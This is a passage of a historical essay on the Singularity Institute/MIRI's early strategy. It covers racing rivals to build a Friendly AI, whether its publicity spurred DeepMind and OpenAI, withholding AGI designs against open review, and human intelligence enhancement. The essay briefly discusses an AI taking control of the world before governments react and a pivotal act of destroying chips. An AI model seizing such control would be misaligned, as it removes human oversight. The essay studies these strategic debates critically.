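Two years later Yudkowsky no longer insisted that the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, had to build Friendly AI itself. In the 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said that the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it had to happen in a project far more concerned about safety than any that he could see at the time.

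## Could the most careful project also be the first?

Under the no-retries premise, a project that wanted to launch the first Friendly AI had to finish its work on Friendliness before launch. It also had to launch before its rivals, because the Institute expected the first AI to settle the future for everyone. But Friendliness was a large part of the job, and a team that skipped it would probably finish sooner, so the careful team's AI would arrive too late to protect anybody.

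In 2001 Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would add so little work that a careful project could still finish first. By 2008 he thought Friendliness would take however long it took, and that the speed of other projects did not justify launching early.

### A tenth of the work

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that Friendliness might require very deep understanding, even by the standards of people able to build an AI, but relatively little programming. He expected even a project going all out for the Singularity to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because there was so much else to do, and he called this a prediction of his theory. A rival that ignored Friendliness would save a little time, but probably less than it could gain from more money or brighter researchers.

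Suppose a rival needs 10 years to build its AI. The careful project has better people and would need only 9 years if it ignored Friendliness. If Friendliness adds 10% to the work, the careful project takes 9.9 years and finishes first. If it adds 50%, the project takes 13.5 years and loses. Even with a year's advantage, the careful project finishes first only if Friendliness adds less than about 11% to the work, which is just above the most Yudkowsky expected it to add.

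In the winning case, the careful project leads by about five weeks. Any controlled ascent, in which the AI slows its self-improvement so that programmers can guide it, would have to fit into that time. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the ascent to take little time compared with the ordinary differences in speed between projects, and even less if the lead was short. So programmers in a close race would have the least time to check their AI, even though checking it would be no easier.

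The estimate is also in programmer-hours, which don't show how many years a project would take. Hiring more programmers can speed up routine work but does little to speed up work on a theory. Three people could spend six years on a theory and use very few hours by the standards of a big software project. Yudkowsky's figure covered building a Friendly design and filling in its content, but not the time needed to understand the problem, perhaps because he thought his book already contained much of what a project would need.

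Seven years later, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said that his past failures had so far kept him from writing code and had led him to invest "large amounts of time" in better theories of Friendliness. The 2001 estimate could still have been right, since programming might have taken little effort once the theory was ready. But he was still waiting for the theory, and the estimate didn't indicate how long that would take.

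Yudkowsky had made an exception in 2001 for a world with far more computing power than AI needed. In such a world, projects could breed AIs by directed evolution, which would work at least as well as designing them. He thought evolution would make Friendliness somewhat harder to achieve and everything else much quicker, so most of the programmers' effort would go into teaching the AI to be Friendly. A project that "cheated" by skipping that work would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

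He gave no calculation, but if each project independently has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred. With that many competitors, the Institute's own care would make very little difference.

Even with less computing power, the careful project needed an advantage to offset its extra work. Yudkowsky hoped this would be intelligence. He recognized that funding might matter more, in which case humanity's safety would depend on how widely other researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He also hoped that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be the ones deliberately trying for it, because he expected them to have thought more about Friendliness. The Institute had little money, so its chance of coming first depended heavily on these hopes being right.

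### "Not being graded on a curve"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that when he raised Friendliness with other AGI researchers, they told him that if they delayed their work for safety, projects that didn't care would get there first. He had once said similar things himself. He suspected that such people could easily picture a headline about somebody else's success, but that the possibility of their own mistake killing six billion people did not seem quite real to them.

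He may have been right about their psychology, but people who are too afraid of losing a race may still be losing it. His better argument was that he was "not being graded on a curve". A student graded on a curve can pass by doing better than the rest of the class, but an AI project has to solve its problem, which is no easier when every other team is worse or when time is short. "Don't have enough time? Too bad," he told one commenter. Beating a rival was therefore no reason to launch an AI without knowing that it was safe.

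A reader named Samantha asked whether anyone could ever be 100% certain of that. Yudkowsky said he wasn't asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what made the AI Friendly and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI had this property when it started. The proof could assume that the chips worked properly. He also wanted a formal account of how the AI would decide to modify itself, including what it would try to prove before each change. He thought anything less would not make people "actually think about the problem". He didn't say what probability of success meeting this standard would give.

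He gave another reason that, like the last, concerns how researchers work. He wrote that someone should in theory be able to watch both the rivals and the problem, but that in practice nobody would manage it, and they would start leaving out parts of the problem to save time. This advice is sensible for someone working on a theory that may take years, but less useful to a team that has a half-finished theory and learns that a rival will launch in four days.

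### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg argued in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a project that insisted on solving it beforehand would probably not be the first to build one. The Institute was one small group among many, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem than the others while allowing itself fewer methods. Legg wrote that if another project built powerful AGI first, the Institute's work was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

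He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If someone was going to launch an AGI, he wanted it to be a team that had at least considered the danger, because he thought that team's machine would "only probably kill us", whereas another team's almost certainly would.

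Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster unless you knew your plan led to a good outcome. A team that has promised to launch only a Friendly AI can't save time by leaving out Friendliness, because it would then have nothing it was willing to launch. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness is a kind of AGI problem in which many of the possible solutions are ruled out as unstable.

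Nesov's reply is a good argument against hurrying when disaster is certain to follow. But Legg was comparing a poor chance of success with a worse one, and hurrying can be worthwhile if it secures the better of the two.

### A 10% chance against a 1% chance

Suppose a rival will certainly launch its AI next month, with a 1% chance that things go well. The careful project could launch this month with a 10% chance, and if its AI turned out Friendly, it would stop the rival. Launching would therefore raise humanity's chances from 1% to 10%. Nobody would get a second attempt after the rival's launch either, so a team that refused to launch would need some reason beyond the no-retries premise.

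Nesov accepted the basic point. In a later comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that a plan known to have a 1% chance of success already counts as a design for Friendly AI, though not a very good one, and that a team should launch it if disaster is otherwise 99.9% probable. Yudkowsky called this a good reply and joked that he had wondered who was "channeling" him. So the rule against launching had at least one exception, and the dispute with Legg was mostly about whether any real team could know it was in that position.

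One reason for refusing is that there may still be time, since in most races nobody knows that a rival will launch next month. Suppose that another year of research would raise the careful project's chance of success from 10% to 40%, but that if the rival launches during that year, humanity is left with the rival's 1% chance. Waiting is then better if the rival is less than about 77% likely to launch within the year. If a further year would raise the chance only from 40% to 44%, the project should wait only if that likelihood is below about 9%.

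A commenter called Yvain asked Yudkowsky roughly this question. Yvain reasoned that an AI built with an incomplete theory of Friendliness was more likely to be Friendly than one built by people who had never considered the matter, so the careful project should keep researching until the last moment at which it could still win, and then build. Since Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop researching until he was completely satisfied, Yvain concluded that he must have a very low opinion of his competitors.

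Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He thought that any AGI researchers clever enough to be a serious threat would soon see the danger, as he had in 2002, and realize that they had to slow down. The rest would waste years on vague and frustrating methods. This was a new answer to the problem of coming first. Careful work now took longer, but he hoped that careless projects would also be slow. He admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point", himself, and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

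The grounds for this hope were weak. A later commenter pointed out that intelligent people can want different things, and that some, like oil executives, may be willing to take more risks with other people's lives. Intelligent people may also work for institutions that push them to continue. Since then, companies have made rapid progress with large neural networks that nobody understands to the standard Yudkowsky demanded. They haven't built the superintelligence he feared, so the race isn't over, but working without that understanding hasn't slowed them as much as he hoped.

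Even if there is no time left, the team may doubt its own estimate. In the example, launching stops helping only if the team has overestimated its chances by a factor of ten or more. That would be a large error in most fields, but it is an ordinary one for an estimate about a kind of machine nobody has built. The rival's 1% may also be wrong, but the comparison depends on whether the team is biased in its own favor, as people usually are.

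In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a critical look back at the Institute's plan, Wei Dai (2025) declined to endorse another participant's suggestion that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai's reason was that people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. If five similar teams each believe that their own AI has a 10% chance of turning out well and the others' have 1%, they will all hurry, and at least four of them must be wrong. A commenter on the 2008 essay was milder, saying that the argument for cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless was "not wrong", but that people went wrong when they applied it in a biased way.

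Nesov had a more radical doubt about figures such as 10%. He compared Friendliness to a secret key 150 binary digits long. Someone who knows 100 of the digits and finds ten more at the last minute improves the odds of guessing the key about a thousandfold, but only to one in a trillion. On this view, following Legg's advice to make the first AGI as safe as possible would improve the chance of success but leave it negligible. Nesov thought it would be very strange to find a solution known to have a 1% chance of working. A team that understood the problem that well would probably go on to become almost sure of its answer.

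But a team can be partly confident about an all-or-nothing outcome. It might have a complete theory of Friendliness and think the theory is 10% likely to be right. That estimate is sensible even though the AI will either work or kill everyone. Nesov's comparison is a good reason to distrust a team that has patched a few holes in an ordinary AGI and calls the result 10% safe. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a team with a worked-out theory that it can't fully check. Another commenter doubted that outcomes were all or nothing, and warned that treating them that way could cause serious problems if they weren't.

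The team might also refuse on moral grounds, since many people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one. By its own estimate, the team has a nine in ten chance of killing everyone if it launches, whereas if it holds back and everyone dies, the rival will have killed them. Someone who gives this distinction great weight could refuse to launch even while agreeing that launching would improve humanity's chances. But people who accept the distinction often make exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and here launching would raise the chance that everyone on Earth survives by nine percentage points.

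Yudkowsky didn't rely on this reason in the essay. He wrote that only the action matters, not the reasons for it, because clever arguments for taking a risk don't stop it from killing you. Legg turned this against his critics, telling Nesov that if somebody else launches the first AGI, nature "kills you just the same", however committed you are to the theory of Friendliness.

The possibility that time remains is a reason to delay a launch, not to refuse it. Doubt about one's own estimate is a stronger reason against launching, and it fits Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002. But that doubt rests on a claim about how badly people judge their own projects, which is separate from the no-retries premise. Someone could fully accept the premise, trust their own judgement, and launch.

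### Did announcing the plan create rivals?

All these calculations assume a fixed number of rivals, but the Institute's publicity may have persuaded more people to enter the race. That could have lowered the Institute's chance of finishing first even if its own work went no slower. Suppose each rival is equally likely to finish at any time between 8 and 18 years from now, independently of the others. A careful project that needs 9.9 years beats a single rival 81% of the time, four rivals about 43% of the time, and nine only about 15% of the time.

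Dai thinks something like this happened. He had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004, when he wanted it to highlight the dangers of unsafe AI and explore other routes to greater intelligence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he claimed that the plan to build a Friendly AI "predictably inspired others" to join the race, and named the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. He also thought it had made it very hard for people calling for a pause to attract attention and resources. (His other objections concern whether a small team should attempt such a launch at all.)

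Steven Byrnes replied that Dai had treated two decisions as one. The Institute had decided to try to build a Friendly AI and to tell people loudly how important and dangerous superintelligence would be, and it could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that the building plan itself had done much to speed up the race. He would be surprised if Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had started the company partly because he expected the Institute to succeed and wanted to beat it. He guessed that Hassabis expected the Institute to fail and considered it a safety group irrelevant to the technical race, particularly since DeepMind took a very different approach to research.

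Byrnes thought there was a much stronger case that the publicity had brought superintelligence closer, though it had also helped to create the field of AI alignment. He noted that Dai had himself asked for more publicity about the dangers in 2004. Byrnes had not been involved at the time, and he described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy. If he is right, the Institute could not have avoided the problem by giving up its plan to build an AI, because an organization that only warned people would also have attracted rivals.

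Another reader asked Dai for evidence that the plan had caused anyone to join. The best-documented connection is Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Peter Thiel in 2010, reported in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to build an AGI, and Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, then worth about $2.25 million. This made Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

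Thiel already donated to the Institute, and The New Atlantis described him on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit, moderated by the Institute's Michael Vassar. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction but found none. Yudkowsky might have thought DeepMind would be unusually careful, or he might simply have been doing an acquaintance a favor. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, so the introduction probably mattered. But Hassabis was already trying to start a company, so the introduction is evidence that Yudkowsky helped a rival get funding, not that his plan gave DeepMind its purpose.

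Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article that Dai cites. If so, the influence began while Yudkowsky still wanted to hurry and had not yet taken the possibility of a failed launch seriously. Byrnes made a similar point about the date. The talk may have led Legg to become a competitor, but it can't have done so by announcing the cautious strategy of 2008.

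The Institute's connection with OpenAI is less direct and comes mainly from its earlier help to DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk lost his stake when Google bought the company. He then helped to found OpenAI in 2015, because he was angry about losing DeepMind and thought that Larry Page, who ran Google, was far too optimistic about AI.

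The Institute may also have created competitors through its argument for building an AI itself, a possibility that neither Dai's explanation nor Byrnes's quite covers. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. The Institute had given much the same reason for its own project. Anyone who accepts that argument can apply it to their own team, especially if, like Legg in 2008, they think the Institute is going to lose. Legg could have reached this view without Yudkowsky's help, and no document shows that he borrowed it. But the argument for building an AI was a large part of what the Institute publicized, so it is hard to attribute the harm to the publicity alone rather than partly to the plan.

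## Why withhold the design of a general AI?

The Institute's publicity may have drawn rivals into the race, but with a working design they would also know how to build an AI. If a careless team copied the design and left out Friendliness, the Institute's own research could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Withholding AGI designs therefore seems the most natural precaution among the Institute's four conclusions, but it is the least documented of them in the 2000s. By 2001 the Institute had decided to keep its code closed, but for practical reasons. It published its theories of intelligence, and in 2008 it helped fund an open-source AGI project. It did not adopt a general policy of secrecy until 2018.

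### Closed code, open theory

In July 2001 a member of the Extropians list asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers develop open-source software. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that the Institute might open-source some of its tools, but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of project for open source. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as the developers of Linux did because similar systems already existed. He added that an open-source project is hard to start without running code that does something cool, and a general intelligence might need a huge amount of code before it could say hello. Open source also suits loosely organized teams, he wrote, and an AI would probably need a very close-knit one, especially at first.

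Yudkowsky's correspondent had asked directly whether outside volunteers could damage the Institute's mission. In his answer, Yudkowsky didn't mention the possibility that somebody might misuse the code. In a second post that day, he called the work a "closed-source project" but was willing to give isolated pieces of it to part-time volunteers.

The Institute shared theory much more freely. Besides spreading *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could, it published ideas about how to build the intelligence itself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a mind as a system with five levels, which are, from lowest to highest, code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He wrote it for a book that Ben Goertzel, who was developing his own AGI, was editing with Cassio Pennachin, which suggests that he was not determined to keep AGI ideas from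 other builders.

Yudkowsky was also looking for help. In November 2002, Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, criticized the attitude that readers of the paper would either get it or not. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he only needed enough people to understand the theory "to help out on building a seed AI", and that Sandberg was thinking like an academic.

Yudkowsky may have kept some details to himself. In April 2001, Adrian Tymes (2001) urged him to post his development specifications as well as the grand plan, and warned that otherwise the AI would probably never exist. Tymes also pointed out that people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves into thinking it is organized enough to build from. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether Yudkowsky was withholding a specification or had not finished one.

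### Thieves

Yudkowsky was writing about danger by December 2004. Justin Corwin, who wanted to explain to investors what AI was good for, had worried that piracy, espionage and reverse engineering might make a developer's commercial position "very tenuous". Yudkowsky questioned that description of the uncontrolled spread of a technology "easily capable of wiping out the world".

He said he didn't intend to build anything user-friendly enough to steal. He thought thieves would have trouble giving a stolen Friendly AI a new purpose, much as someone who steals the manuscript of *The Lord of the Rings* can't flip a switch to give it a different hero. He admitted that the thieves might still blow up the world.

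This is much closer to an argument for secrecy than anything in his posts of 2001. But the remark is about protecting a finished AI, in a long reply about something else, and he doesn't say what researchers should publish. His comments from these years express a worry but fall well short of a policy. Even in the early 2010s, the Institute decided case by case whether to keep research secret, and considered many questions harmless enough to discuss in public.

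### What the argument needs

Someone who wants to turn this worry into a rule against publishing AGI designs, while still spreading the theory of Friendliness, needs at least four claims:

- Other people would use the design without making the AI Friendly.
- The design would help them build an AI much sooner than they otherwise could.
- Researchers can separate knowledge of how to build an AGI from knowledge of how to make it Friendly.
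- Secrecy prevents more harm than it causes.

The no-retries premise raises the stakes of all four, because nobody could undo a careless team's launch. It isn't evidence for any of them.

Yudkowsky had some grounds for the first claim. In the 2004 post he told Corwin that adding safety to an existing plan requires actually changing the plan, and that he had "never seen any other AI researcher do that". This was only his own experience, but he knew the field, which was small. The claim also doesn't require malice, since a well-meaning team could easily believe that its AI was safe when it wasn't.

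The second claim is only true if the design works. Keeping a failed design secret protects nobody, and publishing it might even slow rivals down by wasting their time. If the design works, secrecy delays other people until they find it themselves, which could take thirty years or a few months. They also need computers powerful enough to run it. Corwin saw no reason to think that AI would require special hardware, or that only its developers would have the experience to use it. If he was right, a copied design could be dangerous almost immediately.

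The third claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the Institute's thinking. In February 2002 Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that building a seed AI would be 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness. That split suggests that the parts are separable, and that the Institute could publish its work on Friendliness and withhold the rest. By 2004, however, he thought that making an AI Friendly meant using only algorithms whose workings he understood, within a complete theory that everything had to fit, so Friendliness now affected the choice of every part.

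If Friendliness runs through the whole design, the Institute can't easily explain it to other teams without explaining a good deal about how to build an AGI. But removing Friendliness may be much easier than building it in. A thief who copied the code could replace the AI's goals, or damage them by accident, without understanding the theory behind them. The belief that nobody can add Friendliness at the end therefore makes it both more dangerous to publish designs and harder to publish the theory of Friendliness on its own.

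One argument for secrecy resembles the no-retries premise but doesn't depend on it. A team can publish a withheld design later but can never take back a published one, so when in doubt, it seems better to wait. But a team that waits a year loses a year of criticism, and may launch its AI without ever getting any.

### Who finds the mistake?

People who accept that there will be no second attempt could equally conclude that the design should be public. If nobody can fix a fatal error after launch, somebody has to find it beforehand, and the people who made the error are badly placed to do so.

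Bill Hibbard argued for publishing AI designs in *Open Source AI*, written after Goertzel joined the Institute in 2007. The paper took up a dispute between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg. Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard thought this didn't help, because an AI's intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. If no guarantee was possible, he wrote, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. If a proof was possible, it would still have to be published, because mathematical proofs often contain errors that a large community could look for, and the community could also check that the AI's design met the conditions of the proof.

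Hibbard's second reason for openness was that secrecy encourages corruption. He regarded the designers of a superhuman AI as agents of all humanity, whether they liked it or not, and thought they would be intensely tempted to serve themselves. He rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments have arguably been right to keep secret, because those weapons are only good for killing, so the people who control them have reasons not to use them. A small group that used an AI selfishly would become more powerful, and could use it to stop anyone else from building one.

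He recognized that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design, and answered that better people should build AI first and have their AIs prevent bad ones. He thought years or even decades might pass between human-level AI and an explosive rise in its intelligence, because minds need time to learn. Democratic governments, with their much greater resources, would then have time to react and win. Anyone who forecasts a hard takeoff can't rely on this answer. His argument about finding errors applies at any speed, and is stronger if the takeoff is hard.

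The futurist Jamais Cascio made a similar case at the Institute's own Singularity Summit in September 2007. According to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a team from the Singularity Institute interviewed him the night before and put the video on its website. In IEET's *Open the Future*, Cascio argued that broad access to the relevant tools and knowledge would let millions of people look for dangerous flaws, as already happens with free software.

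The no-retries premise seriously weakens the comparison with free software. Volunteers find many of the faults in free software by running it, and the developers then release a corrected version. With a general AI, the premise implies that the important faults must be found before launch. Anyone with a complete copy of the code could also launch it, so the decision to launch would pass from one careful team to the hastiest person with a large enough computer. Publishing a proof is less dangerous than publishing the code, but reviewers may need to see the code to know whether the proof applies to it.

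### Proofs that failed

In 2025, Wei Dai applied the case for outside review to the Institute's plan. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, another commenter imagined a team that had a real solution, "triple quadruple checked everything" and worked out a sane and moral way to govern what came next. Dai replied that nobody could trust such checks from a small team aiming for speed and secrecy.

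Dai's example was cryptography, the design of codes and secure communications. Cryptographers have published proofs that particular systems were secure, and people used those systems widely before someone showed, years later, that they weren't. The error was often in an assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. Other researchers could read these proofs and had a strong incentive to find mistakes in them. Dai considered cryptography a simpler and much better understood problem than Friendliness.

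Proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often, but people can usually test an algorithm and say fairly exactly what a correct result would be. Friendliness is much harder to define exactly, and nobody can test it under the conditions that matter most without launching the AI.

The other participant replied that many people are overconfident about systems they built themselves, but this doesn't mean an expert can never know that a system is secure. They said that with a lot of work and care, people can make systems that are probably secure, though the guarantees depend on certain mathematical conjectures and cover only certain kinds of attack. That is true, but experts can be sure of a proof and still be wrong about what it leaves out, which is what went wrong in Dai's example. I expect a closed team would check its algebra much better than its assumptions, since its members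 probably joined partly because they shared those assumptions.

Dai's example also counts somewhat against relying on openness. Public review took years to find the flaws, which would be too late if an AI had already been launched. The example is therefore a better argument for not launching an AI than for publishing its design.

Suppose a team's own checks leave a 30% chance that its design has a fatal flaw. If publishing the design would let outsiders find two-thirds of such flaws in time for the team to fix them, that chance falls to 10%. Publishing is then worthwhile if it adds less than about a 22% chance that a careless group copies the design and launches first. If outsiders would find only one flaw in ten, that limit falls to about 4%.

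The team could also show the design to a few people it trusts. Suppose the chance that all goes well is 70% with no reviewers, each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding the flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the design, and a leak always ends in disaster. The chance of success is then about 74% with ten reviewers and about 59% with fifty, so a little outside review could be better than complete secrecy or a large panel. These numbers hold only if the reviewers are independent, though, and ten friends of the team would probably miss the same things.

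### Paying for an open-source AGI

OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could copy, is the best test of how firmly the Institute held to secrecy. The Institute sponsored it under the leadership of Goertzel, who became director of research in early 2007. The grant came in 2008, the same year Yudkowsky publicly demanded a proof of Friendliness before launch.

An organization that believed in withholding AGI designs as a matter of principle would not have supported OpenCog. The Institute may have thought the project was too far from success to be dangerous. Goertzel was also likely to work on AGI with or without the Institute's money, so supporting him may have seemed a good way to keep some influence over how he did it. Or perhaps the Institute had no agreed view on withholding designs. Goertzel later rejected its case for provable Friendliness, which left him much less reason to hide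 code.

A team could publish its early work and keep its later work secret without contradicting itself. Early code attracts help and criticism, and can't yet do much harm. But the team has to know when to stop publishing, which is hard if it doesn't know the takeoff threshold. Even after it stopped, other people would still have everything already released, and could continue from the last open version on faster computers.

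Hibbard cited the sponsorship as a sign that leadership of the Institute was becoming less concentrated in Yudkowsky. He found the Institute's general position puzzling. Yudkowsky wanted AI to meet strict constraints but had expressed contempt for politics, and Hibbard couldn't see who would enforce the constraints if governments didn't. He wondered whether the Institute meant to create an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. If so, he didn't understand why it put so much effort into publicity.

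The opposite criticism came in 2009, about a different program. A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* objected that an open-source reconstruction of Lenat's EURISKO was a road "that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI", and was glad that nobody had published the original source code. The objection applies more strongly to OpenCog, which aimed at general intelligence from the start and received funding from the Institute.

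### Private by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. It continued to publish some of its more theoretical work.

MIRI's researchers were trying to understand the basic workings of intelligence well enough to make an AI safe, and MIRI said it feared that the same insights would help other people build more capable AI sooner. It also said it wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without worrying about whether they could safely share them, and to spend their time on research rather than on explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

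The fear of helping others build a general AI extends the old worry about publishing designs to research that might produce a design. MIRI no longer counted on being able to separate safety research from capability research in advance, so it kept both private until it had reviewed the results. The wish for freedom and focus has little to do with catastrophe and, like Yudkowsky's reasons for closed code in 2001, would make sense for a small team working on almost any difficult problem.

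The 2025 debate shows some of the drawbacks of secrecy. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, yet said he understood the four or five years of confidential research much less well than the rest. He could only guess that MIRI had perhaps been trying to build an aligned AI itself. Dai believed there was a flaw in the job Yudkowsky had in mind for a later, more limited kind of AI, but Yudkowsky had kept the job secret. Dai couldn't remember why, so he didn't know whether he was allowed to discuss it. Instead, he criticized a publicly known example, destroying the world's advanced computer chips, and said he thought the real plan had similar problems, which readers couldn't check.

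In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Outside critics might have predicted this and saved MIRI a few years, or they might have had nothing useful to say about a problem no one has yet solved. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and other researchers could repeat the same mistakes.

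The report is some evidence in favor of closed teams. The Institute's defenders had hoped that a small, careful group could abandon an approach it couldn't show to be safe, and MIRI did abandon one without outsiders forcing it to. But MIRI stopped because it had no solution it believed in. A team that believes in its solution, as Dai's cryptographers did, has to find a flaw in something that appears to work.

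## Did the same premise allow other strategies?

People in the 2000s who believed that nobody would get a second attempt at the first superhuman AI had options other than building it themselves. They could try to make humans more intelligent first, warn everyone and try to delay the AI, or work out a theory of Friendliness and hand it to a better-equipped project. The Institute knew about all three options and put some effort into the last two, but it kept its own AI at the center of its plans through the 2000s.

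### Smarter people first

The Institute's account of its purpose allowed for enhancing human intelligence, by biological or other means. The introduction on its website, which the blogger Nova copied in April 2004, listed three possible ways to create smarter-than-human intelligence: enhancing the brain, linking brains directly to computers, and AI.

The no-retries premise gives human intelligence enhancement some appeal. If there is only one attempt, it makes sense to improve the people who will make it. Many forms of enhancement can also fail without catastrophe. If a drug doesn't raise anyone's intelligence, researchers can try another, and a child who turns out less intelligent than they hoped doesn't endanger humanity.

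Yudkowsky was at first skeptical of biological intelligence enhancement. A correspondent suggested presenting the case for transhumanism in "meat terms", because talk about the Institute required people to accept that both superintelligence and AI were possible. In November 2001, Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence enhancement* that this was a question of public relations. It would arise only if unbiased reasoning had already shown a reasonable probability that biologically enhanced humans would play a part in the Singularity. He dismissed uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer, as "post-Singularity technology".

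A year later, Yudkowsky was more favorable to research on enhancement. In a post of 9 December 2002, which a commenter quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he welcomed it but doubted that anyone would fund it. He had collected ideas for it while comparing strategies, before he specialized in AI.

His reason for working on AI instead was mainly cost. Seventeen months later the Institute was looking for donors to match $10,000, so it almost certainly couldn't have afforded a biology laboratory, but one person on a salary could work on the theory of AI. That was a sensible reason for a tiny charity to choose AI, but it doesn't show that AI was the better route for anyone with more money.

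Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument in his chapter on AI and global risk, in a passage that a blog reprinted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009). He didn't think humans could go on indefinitely without some mind exceeding the present upper limit on intelligence, so they would eventually have to face one for the first time. If they won that first round, smarter minds could help them with later ones. On this view, the first smarter mind could also be an enhanced human, and anyone planning to upgrade people far beyond the human range would need to worry about irreversible errors.

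He argued that if AI is far harder than human enhancement, enhanced humans will arrive first anyway, and work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. But AI may be easier, just as building a Boeing 747 may be easier than inflating a bird to the same size, and in that case waiting for enhancement could be fatal. He saw only a "relatively small region of possibility" in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help, though he claimed no great confidence in this. He wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

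In 2011 Wei Dai described a case in which working on Friendly AI would do harm. In his scenario, building a careless AI is about as hard as enhancing humans, and building a Friendly AI is much harder than either. Enhancement and the careless AI are in a close race. The Friendly AI project can't win, but it takes money and talent away from enhancement, and its discoveries may help the careless project. How likely this is depends on how much harder Friendly AI is than AI in general. Yudkowsky had reason to dismiss the possibility in 2001, when he expected Friendliness to add at most a tenth to the programming, but he had much less reason to by 2008.

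Dai argued that there must be a level of intelligence below which nobody has a real chance of building a Friendly AI. He guessed that this level was higher than the one needed to build an unFriendly AI, since humans seemed to him just barely clever enough to do that and it would be surprising if the two levels were the same. He pictured the risk of an accidental disaster as an upside-down U plotted against the builders' ability. Builders with too little ability produce no AI, those with enough produce a Friendly one, and those in between risk causing a disaster. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay serious AI work until they had grown up.

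In the 2025 debate over *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Steven Byrnes doubted that intelligence enhancement would help. He argued that existing geniuses have mostly done more for unFriendly AI than for Friendly AI. He started by assuming that more geniuses would speed up all research equally and bring the same disaster sooner. If AI is 20 years away and a theory of Friendliness is 40, doubling the speed of both means they arrive in 10 and 20 years, and the theory is still too late. With these figures, enhancement would have to speed up work on Friendliness more than twice as much as work on AI for the theory to arrive first.

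That could happen under Dai's upside-down U, since people beyond the dangerous middle might see the danger and stop. Byrnes didn't think this fitted the people he could observe, whose raw intelligence seemed largely unrelated to how good their judgement about AI was. He had more sympathy for also selecting embryos for personality. But the science for that didn't exist, and he later added that parents would have no particular reason to choose children who would help with the problem rather than make it worse.

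Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had reached a similar position in 2013. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they tackled the right problems and weren't racing against careless projects. He thought they were more likely to lack philosophical skill than IQ, and he wasn't convinced that philosophical skill kept rising with IQ above about 140. He also worried that intelligence enhancement would spread widely, speed up the economy and so speed up AI.

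His estimate is a reason to doubt that enhancement is necessary, but hardly a reason to expect a small team to finish in time. A commenter thought he should have asked how often a team that believed it had a Friendly AI would be right, because in practice it might have only one attempt. The commenter expected enhanced people to be right more often, so on this view the no-retries premise supports enhancing people first.

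Enhancement never got far as a strategy among the Institute's supporters. Around 2011 Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing for it and told Dai that most of the two dozen people he showed it to agreed, or nearly did. In 2025 Dai said he would be surprised if Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI had nothing to do with enhancement's failure to get further, but he admitted he had no direct evidence. Another participant thought Yudkowsky's rejection had been "fairly tepid". In recent years that participant had suggested that enhancement needed more money and talent, and several times people replied that MIRI was surely already working on it, though it wasn't.

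### Warning others and waiting

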